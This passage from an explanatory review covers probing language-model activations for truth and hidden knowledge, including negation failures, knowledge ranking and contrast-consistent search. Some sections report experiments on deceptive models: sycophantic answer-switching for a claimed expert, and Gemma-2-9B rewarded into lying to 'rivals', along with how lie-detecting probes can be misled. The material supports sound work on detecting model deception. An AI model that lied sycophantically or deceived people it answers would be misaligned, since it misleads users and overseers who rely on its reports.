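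A probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a good score on the training statements means very little. In the main model that Poulis and colleagues studied, w has 4,096 weights, and none of their training sets had more than 1,400 statements. A probe therefore needs to be tested on new statements, preferably about a different topic. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five of their topics and tested on the sixth, so a probe could not do well just by learning facts about the topics in its training set, such as the chemical elements.

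### The early claim

Azaria and Mitchell expected a model's activations to represent whether a statement is true, because this information helps the model predict what comes next. A writer may well follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by adding that people used to believe this, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. On unseen topics, at the best of five layers, it classified 71% of statements correctly for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When asked directly whether a statement was true, OPT-6.7b scored at most 52%, and three or five worked examples brought the average to only 54%. The researchers had set the decision threshold at the average, so a bad threshold does not explain the low score. But OPT-6.7b had no post-training as an assistant,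 so it may simply have been bad at answering questions in that form.

The paper's title overstates the evidence. The researchers supplied most of the statements, so the model was reading falsehoods rather than producing them. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote itself, the probe at the best layer had an AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64%. It classified too many sentences as true, and raising the threshold increased its accuracy to 71%. When asked directly whether the same sentences were true, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time.

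A model can write something that its activations mark as false without lying. Azaria and Mitchell point out that an early word can commit it to an error. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and the version of GPT-4 they tried added "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. The model may have the information to recognise the error only after making it.

### When the probe does the work

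If activations preserve every word of a statement, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any task from them, even if the model hasn't computed the answers itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this, using probes that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. Its *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

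| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Many researchers use linear probes for this reason, though these miss anything a model stores in a more complicated form. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recover from the first layer.

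Truth probes pass similar checks fairly well. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled their labels at random, the probe reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training statements, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not just memorising. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The probes were therefore reading something the model had learned in training. But randomising the weights removes everything a model has learned, including which words usually go together, so this check can't show that the probes were reading truth.

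A stricter control trains a classifier on the words alone, without a language model, and treats its score as a floor. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this control to probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. After training on comparisons between numbers, the words-only classifier got 49% on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both got 97%. Wording can't explain the probes' accuracy here. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the words-only classifier got 0%, presumably because the same two numbers in the same order now have the opposite answer. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe got 7%, barely above the floor. The larger model's probe got 55%, which is well above the floor but would look like guessing to someone who assumed a floor of 50%.

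Researchers can also build the test so that shortcuts fail. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for probes that detect what a user's request requires, rather than truth. A request could require outside information, calculation, or a change to an outside system, such as a booking. They kept five domains out of part of the training data and wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like a request for live data, but the request itself includes the number. On these 220 requests, the probes beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings by 20 to 24 percentage points.

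On the main test, their probes made all three judgments correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, and the same models did much worse when prompted to classify the requests in words. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned the researchers' categories, which include special rules about verbs, from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given four examples.

### Truth, or something that accompanies it

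Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similarly good scores on unseen topics. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that detects truth should classify these correctly, since they concern the same facts.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
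|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, training without negations | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, training with the facts and some negations | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies, training without negations | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, training with the originals and some negations | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

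Five of the six probes trained without negations did worse than guessing on negated statements. A score of 37% is more informative than 50% would be, because the probe must have picked up a feature whose relation to truth reverses when "not" is added. For example, it might have tracked how well the words in a statement fit together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together equally well with or without "not", but adding "not" makes a true statement false. Adding the original statements and the other topic's negations to the training data brought accuracy to only 53% to 63%.

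Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by whether the animal is standing on grass or sand. More varied training data would remove some shortcuts, including the one about negation, but they argue that labelled data can never remove them all. Researchers can label only statements with a clear and agreed answer, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. The remaining statements tend to be verifiable, widely believed and found in textbooks, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" does as well on them as a probe for truth. It may do better if some labels are wrong. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but doubtful. Similarly, the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described outscores an honest reporter when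 people label a scene they have misunderstood.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a truth probe to false claims that people of a past era believed, and concedes that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A second probe, trained to separate claims the era believed from claims it too would have rejected, found a direction nearly at right angles to the first. The model therefore seems to represent both properties, but a researcher who looks only for truth won't find the other one. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists the need to choose a property before training the probe among the method's basic limits.

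Even a probe that detects truth may be reading information the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem with an uncle whose stock tips are reliably wrong. His nephew can forecast the market well by reversing every tip, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or buy stocks based on them. Likewise, a probe's probability is not the model's own degree of confidence, because the probe is trained to be accurate, not to match the model.

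They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding. A pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Probing tests the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did in experiments that a later section describes.

### How far truth probes generalise now

Bao and colleagues attributed the failure on negations to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight models. The probes failed on all six topics for the two versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and for Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a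 success, which is very lenient, but the trend across models is fairly convincing. LLaMA 30b is also older than all eight of these models.

Bürger and colleagues had offered a different explanation in 2024. They described two directions in the activations. The general direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they are negated. The second also separates them, but it depends on *polarity*, so the true and false sides swap when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on statements without negations learns a mixture of the two directions, because both separate the true statements from the false ones in its training data. If the second direction dominates the mixture, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

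Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the general and polarity-dependent directions changes across the model's layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and the general direction's share was larger after that. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last few layers of their model.

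In current models, negation no longer seems to be a serious problem if researchers train probes with it in mind. *Social Priors* (2026) uses Bürger and colleagues' method to fit the general direction on Qwen3-32B and reports an AUC of 1.0 for plain statements and for negated ones, measured separately. The criticism has also changed how people judge probes. For instance, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as the reason for prioritising performance on unfamiliar data.

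Bao and colleagues then tested whether probes transfer to harder cases on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though usually less well on "or". They also worked on question-and-answer pairs from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). On MMLU, they ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Giving three of the five worked examples in the prompt wrong answers made almost no difference, so the probes were responding to the final answer and not to the general reliability of the text.

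The practical gain was modest. Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers to the trivia questions were right 55% of the time, and keeping only the answers that a probe classified as true raised this to 64%. The probe kept 80% of the answers. These figures imply that about a fifth of the rejected answers were right and that the probe caught only about a third of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues add that their probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, so Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection remains unanswered.

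### One truth direction or many

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether different kinds of truth share a direction. They wrote statements true by definition, by observation, by logic and within a work of fiction, and added statements about ethical behaviour. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs above 0.95 within each kind and transferred well between kinds.

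Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth did much worse on two kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55 on both. For *sycophantic lies*, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched its answer. For *expectation-inverted lies*, they asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user would expect falsehoods and a true statement counted as the lie.

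The labels in the second case are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that followed literal truth would have an AUC near 0 there, and one that followed what the user expects would have an AUC near 1. The ordinary probes scored 0.55, so they did neither consistently. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies and tested on ordinary statements had an AUC of about 0.28. It tended to rank false statements above true ones, in line with its training labels. This makes it a poor lie detector, but reversing its verdicts would give 0.72, so the low score isn't evidence that the model had lost the information about which statements were true.

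When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often misses it. After they removed the general directions from the activations, they could still train probes that worked in one domain but were close to guessing in the others. The "spectrum" in the paper's title refers to this mix of general and specialised directions.

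The joint probe is weaker evidence for a single notion of truth than it may seem. Ying and colleagues trained it on labelled examples from every domain they tested it on, so it could be combining several specialised detectors. They raise this possibility themselves, and warn that a new kind of deception might still escape a broadly trained probe.

Post-training seems to have made sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

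Ying and colleagues also show that the angle between two probes' directions, which most researchers use to compare them, is unreliable. This model's activations vary substantially along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions, and the rest add noise to the angle. A measure that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary angle). Reports that two truth directions are "nearly orthogonal" are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the probes differ.

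### Statements that take several steps to check

Truth probes work best on facts that a model can simply recall. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to check. Some statements placed one city in a country, others combined two such facts, and others claimed, for example, that exactly two of five named cities are in Germany. They did the same with sums containing one, two or three operations.

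On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single facts worked on negated and joined facts, but their AUC dropped sharply on counting. Training on a harder task didn't help much. A probe trained to check claims about two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on claims about five, while one trained on five-city claims reached 0.82. Performance began to drop with lists of three cities. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

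The counting result and the arithmetic result may have different causes. A score of 0.82 means that the activations contain a good deal of information about whether the five-city claims are true, so the probe trained on two cities used the wrong direction. With three-operation sums, even a probe trained on such sums had an AUC of only 0.59 under one of the prompts, so the model may not have worked out the answer. Poulis and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not record whether the models could answer these questions, with or without written reasoning. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters, and their harder statements were also longer.

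Probe results also depend on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts turned by almost 90 degrees, though they used the ordinary angle, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. The question also made some probes transfer better. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to statements about cities when the prompt had no instruction, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 when it had one. A model may do more checking when asked to. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) corrupted the statements instead of making them harder, and also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested.

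### Truth and the prescribed answer

Researchers often fit a truth probe on ordinary, honest text and then apply it where a model may be deceiving someone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a below-chance score there doesn't imply that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe could learn to predict either the secret bit or the answer the rules prescribe.

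| Who asks | Truth (the secret bit) | Prescribed answer | Used to fit an ally-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

In the ally rows, the two middle columns are identical, so fitting a probe for truth on those rows is the same calculation as fitting one for the prescribed answer and gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In the rival rows, the columns are opposites, so whenever the probe ranks a pair of cases correctly for truth, it ranks that pair wrongly for the prescribed answer. The two AUCs there must therefore add up to one.

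Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. When the model was talking to a rival, probes fitted only on ally cases had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth across three training runs, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer, the one the model was rewarded for giving. Probes fitted on ally and rival cases together had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be decoded, but the ally-only probes were tracking something else. The mixed probes can't have got their result just from a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and whether an ally or a rival was asking, because the truth matches the prescribed answer for an ally and is its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum gets all four combinations right.

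An ally-only probe sometimes works. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, it had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. But the ally cases don't determine how the probe will rank the rival cases. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every ally case correctly, but their AUCs on the rival cases were 0.080 and 0.986. Jayabahu had fitted the first probe under the prompt used in the test and the second under a different prompt, and did not refit the second for the test. Someone who refitted a probe for each new prompt might mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

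A probe may also follow the answer that a model settles on. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a correctness probe on the first turn of a conversation, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output tracked whichever answer the model kept.

The mixed probe's perfect score should be discounted somewhat. The probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. More importantly, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, such as whether a queue of 74 items is shorter than a queue of 21. The mixed probe scored at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is good evidence that it was detecting a result the model had computed. But none of the models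 deceived rivals reliably in that version, so nobody has yet shown that a probe can recover the bit this well when a model has to infer it and always lies about it.

Mixed fitting also needs examples of deception labelled with the true answer, and someone monitoring a model they haven't yet caught lying doesn't have these. *Did you lie* reports that lie detectors based on activations get much worse when the model lies because of training rather than just a prompt.

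## Answers a model can recognise but does not produce

Language models, like people, can sometimes recognise an answer they don't produce. A probe that classifies one statement at a time can't detect this, because a model may represent "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false without representing what the capital is. Researchers instead score several answers to the same question, and count a model as knowing a fact to the extent that right answers score higher than wrong ones.

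### A right answer given once in thirty tries

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Of 30 sampled replies, 29 named Caerleon and one named Blaenavon, the correct answer. A probe trained to distinguish the model's correct replies from its incorrect ones gave Blaenavon the higher score.

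The probe worked well largely because it read the activations at the answer itself. A chat model tends to wrap its answer in a sentence, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", and most earlier probes read the activations at the end of the reply or the end of the question. On trivia questions, those positions gave AUCs of 0.71 and 0.76 for the Mistral model, compared with 0.85 at the last token of the answer ("Hartford"). A score based on the lowest logit in the reply also improved, from an AUC of 0.63 to 0.75, when computed only over the answer's tokens. A study can therefore exaggerate the gap between a probe and an output-based score if it measures them at different tokens.

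A probe trained on one kind of task rarely did better than output probabilities on another, except where the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Within trivia, though, the probe could be used to choose between answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question, then compared the answer from *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step, with the most frequent answer and the answer the probe scored highest.

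| Trivia questions, by how the model usually replied | Greedy | Most frequent | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Right in at least half of the samples, but not all | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Same wrong answer in at least half, right answer at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |

The most frequent answer is always wrong in the bottom row, because the researchers defined that group as the questions where it is wrong. Choosing at random among the 30 answers was right 15% of the time there, so the probe did much more than avoid the most frequent answer. But on questions the model usually got right, the probe scored ten points lower than the most frequent answer. On the version of the model without post-training, the probe's choices were right 62% of the time overall, compared with 65% for the most frequent answers.

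### Counting correctly ranked pairs

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, turn this observation into a definition of knowledge. They argue that a single reply is poor evidence of knowledge because it depends on the wording of the question and on how the program picks tokens. A right reply also doesn't show that the model would accept another phrasing of the same answer. They propose looking at the scores of all plausible answers instead.

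Take a fact such as "the capital of Australia is Canberra". Its correct answers are all the ways of naming Canberra, and its plausible wrong answers are all the ways of naming other cities. A *scoring function* S uses information from the model to give each answer to a question q a number. Pair every correct answer a with every wrong answer w, and count:

K(q) = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (number of all pairs)

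The overall score, K, averages this over different phrasings of the question. *Perfect knowledge*, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, one scoring function uses output probabilities and another uses activations.

| Answer (invented scores) | Correct? | Score from output probabilities | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.15 | 0.60 |
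| Sydney | No | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Perth | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. The output probabilities rank five correctly but put "Sydney" above "The city of Canberra", so K = 5/6, or 0.83, and K* = 0. The activations rank all six correctly, so K = 1 and K* = 1. Random scores would rank three pairs correctly on average, and all six one time in ten.

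K resembles AUC, but AUC usually pools answers to different questions. A score that tracked only how hard each question is could therefore reach a high AUC, but its K would be zero, because it gives every answer to a question the same value and ties don't count. A misplaced decision threshold, which explained most of the gap that Villuri and colleagues found, can't lower K, because shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change their order.

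Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring function *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities and *internal* if it can use the activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if

average K of one internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out trivial differences. The researchers set it by a test of statistical significance.

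### What three models could rank and could not say

The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. These questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. For the 64% of questions where the model had not produced the dataset's own answer, they added it. A larger model from another family then graded every answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand and estimated that it was over 99% accurate.

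The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. The probe beat the best external score for every model on every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

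P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer is correct when asked, was always the best external score. The models could thus often confirm answers that they were unlikely to generate, and asking them is enough to show this. Hidden knowledge is the narrower claim that a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the model does when asked. Llama's gap between the two was small mainly because Llama was good at confirming answers. The gap would have been considerably larger if the activations had been compared with answer probability alone.

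In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. In 7.2% of questions, it was also true that no sampled answer was correct in any phrasing and that the dataset's answer had a probability below 1%. These made up about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong. Luck can't explain this, because the questions about spouses had more than 200 distinct candidates each on average.

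One of the questions used to test Gemma asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same model name, B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
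| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the candidates perfectly, so K* is 1. K* depends only on the ranking, so it can be 1 even when the probe's scores are low. Here the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, and classifying each candidate as true or false by these scores would reject all six. "Volvo" scores 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065.

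Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a gain of only 2.5 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. Choosing the most probable sampled answer reached 22.3%. Gekhman and colleagues didn't report results for choosing by P(True). When they added the dataset's answer to the list, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, about 52% above greedy decoding. Achieving that gain in practice would require already having the right answer, so they see it as a reason to find better ways of generating candidates.

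The size of the hidden gap did not predict how much a model gained when the probe chose its answers. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only one point, while Llama gained 3.3. K measures how correctly the whole list is ordered, including answers nobody would choose, but picking an answer depends only on which one comes first.

### Every external score, or the three they tried

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores, plus some versions of stated confidence that did badly in early tests. They reply that one internal function is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, because a better one would only widen the gap. This is right about internal functions, but a better external score could close the gap.

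Two design choices may have affected the study's results. Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) by first showing a model several of its own attempts, but this study's prompt showed only the question and the proposed answer. To save computing time, the study also used only one wording of each question, although K is supposed to average over many. Llama's result shows how much a good external score can matter.

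Taken literally, the definition also rules out some internal scores. A model computes its logits from the last layer's activations by a fixed linear step, and its vocabulary has many more tokens than that layer's vector has numbers. Someone with the full list of output probabilities could therefore normally work out the activations almost completely, so any probe on the last layer would also count as an external score. Either hidden knowledge is only what earlier layers contain and the last layer has lost, or "external" has to mean the fairly simple scores that people use. The second reading is more useful, but it limits any result about hidden knowledge to those particular scores.

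### What the probe learned from its labels

The researchers also trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong, but took the external scores directly from the model. This training, rather than the activations, could account for some of the 40%. A fairer test would train a classifier on the same labels using only output probabilities, but the researchers report no such test.

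To make sure the probe could not memorise the test answers, the researchers removed questions that appeared in both the training and test sets. For marriages, they also removed training questions about people who were answers in the test, and the reverse. The probe performed nearly as well with half as many training questions, which suggests that it was learning to read the activations rather than picking up facts.

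Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common, and called this *knowledge-aware probing*. If a probe instead learns from a model's ordinary replies, most of the right ones come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model knows the answer at all, which doesn't help it choose between answers.

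As a side effect, every right answer in the training data was the model's top answer and matched the dataset's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were unusual samples. The probe might therefore have learned to give higher scores to likely answers or tidily written names. Likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because the probe often gave the top score to an answer that the model never produced. Tidiness is harder to rule out, since the answers the researchers added by hand came from the same dataset as the training answers. A classifier given only the text of each candidate would have measured the effect of tidiness, and Villuri and colleagues found that such a classifier can match or beat a probe at judging free-form replies. Still, tidiness alone would rarely put one name above 200 others when many of them are equally tidy.

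A probe may also be detecting information about the question that any model would represent. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model of similar size given the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. The two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of the other's.

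When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions on which the two models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This modestly supports the idea that models hold some private information about what they can recall. Their probes read the question alone, so they can't show whether a model recognises one answer among several. Ranking Gekhman and colleagues' candidate answers using a different model's activations would be informative. If those activations did just as well, the probe would be measuring what models in general represent about authors and bus companies, rather than what Gemma in particular knows.

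### Recognising is easier than producing

A list of candidates gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which company made the Volvo B58 may still pick a bus company over an engine maker, so a high K for one question could come from elimination. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples, so that most were plausible to the model. A test that needs only recognition is still useful, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies one to models that conceal answers. But such a test doesn't explain why a model fails to produce an answer it can recognise.

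In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first token of the right answer, placed at the start of the reply, and let them continue. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. Random first tokens lowered accuracy. In 43% of the errors made by Llama-3.1 8B, one of the model's own likely first tokens could have led to the right answer, but the model chose another.

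Sok and colleagues acknowledge that the cue itself gives information about the answer. A person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing it. They therefore paired questions of the same type, such as two about places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely, and used only questions where the right token was not among its likely candidates. If a cue worked only by narrowing the options, the model should continue both tokens equally confidently. Four models continued the right token more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

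This is good evidence that the model recognises correct answers, but it does so only weakly and can seldom use that recognition. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each answer and keep the continuation it scored highest. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one continuation was correct, but accuracy rose only about as much as with an ordinary search over likely replies. The model was usually more confident when continuing from the right first character than from most others, but it was even more confident when continuing from the wrong one it had originally chosen.

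*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Inside-Out*, looked for the same gap without using activations. It took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counted the fact as *known* if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

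GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, since encoding requires success on one of two tasks and knowing requires success on all four questions. The results on reversed questions don't depend on this difference in definitions. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions about facts it had encoded and 74% of the reversed ones. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. Options make every question easier, but that can't explain why reversed questions stopped being harder than direct ones.

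Written reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Sok and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1 8B. Sampling 16 chains of reasoning produced the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all the model's errors.

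Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems available only in activations may be recall that depends on context, which the right prompt can bring out. If so, some of what *Inside-Out* counted as hidden would become external under a better prompt. They didn't compute K or train probes, so nobody has measured how much of the 40% gap a better prompt would close. Still, very few of the answers missing from 1,000 samples under one prompt may be permanently out of reach.

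A more basic problem is deciding which answers count as recognised. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper with the same main title, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used three methods to read the first token of the right answer from the middle layers of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They called a failed question *readable* if that token scored higher than every one of up to eight tokens from other answers of the same kind. Between 23% and 43% of failures were readable, depending on the model and method. A probe trained on random labels flagged 10 to 15%, compared with the roughly one in nine expected by chance.

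The three methods gave broadly similar totals but often picked out different questions, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures. That is far more than three unrelated guesses would produce, so the methods are detecting something, but whether a model appears to recognise a *particular* answer depends heavily on the method. The readable answers were also not close to being produced. Ruscio and Thompson edited the models' final activations to give the right first token as much support as it has in successful replies, which made most models produce that token on the great majority of failures. When they matched readable failures with unreadable ones that were about equally far from success, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models. They warn against interpreting readability as belief.

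## Searching for knowledge without labels: contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes depend on labels, and where nobody can check the answers, labels record only what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that uses no labels. It relies on the fact that truth is logically consistent, so if "Yes" is the right answer to a question, "No" is the wrong one. They expected few other features of a model's activations to have this consistency, so searching for a feature that has it might find what the model takes to be true.

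*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) treats a model as knowing an answer if a simple probe can extract a confident, logically consistent answer from the model's activations.

### How the search works

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. The researcher adds each answer to each question to make a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token of each.

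The two texts differ in their last word as well as in truth, and a probe could rely on the word instead. A probe that gave every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0 would be perfectly confident and consistent, but it would answer yes to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore *normalise* the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from that of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from that of each "No" text. The invented numbers below show the effect along one direction.

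| Text (invented activations) | True? | Before | Group average | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | Yes | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | No | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | No | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | Yes | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Before normalisation, the last word accounts for most of the variation. Afterwards only truth is left.

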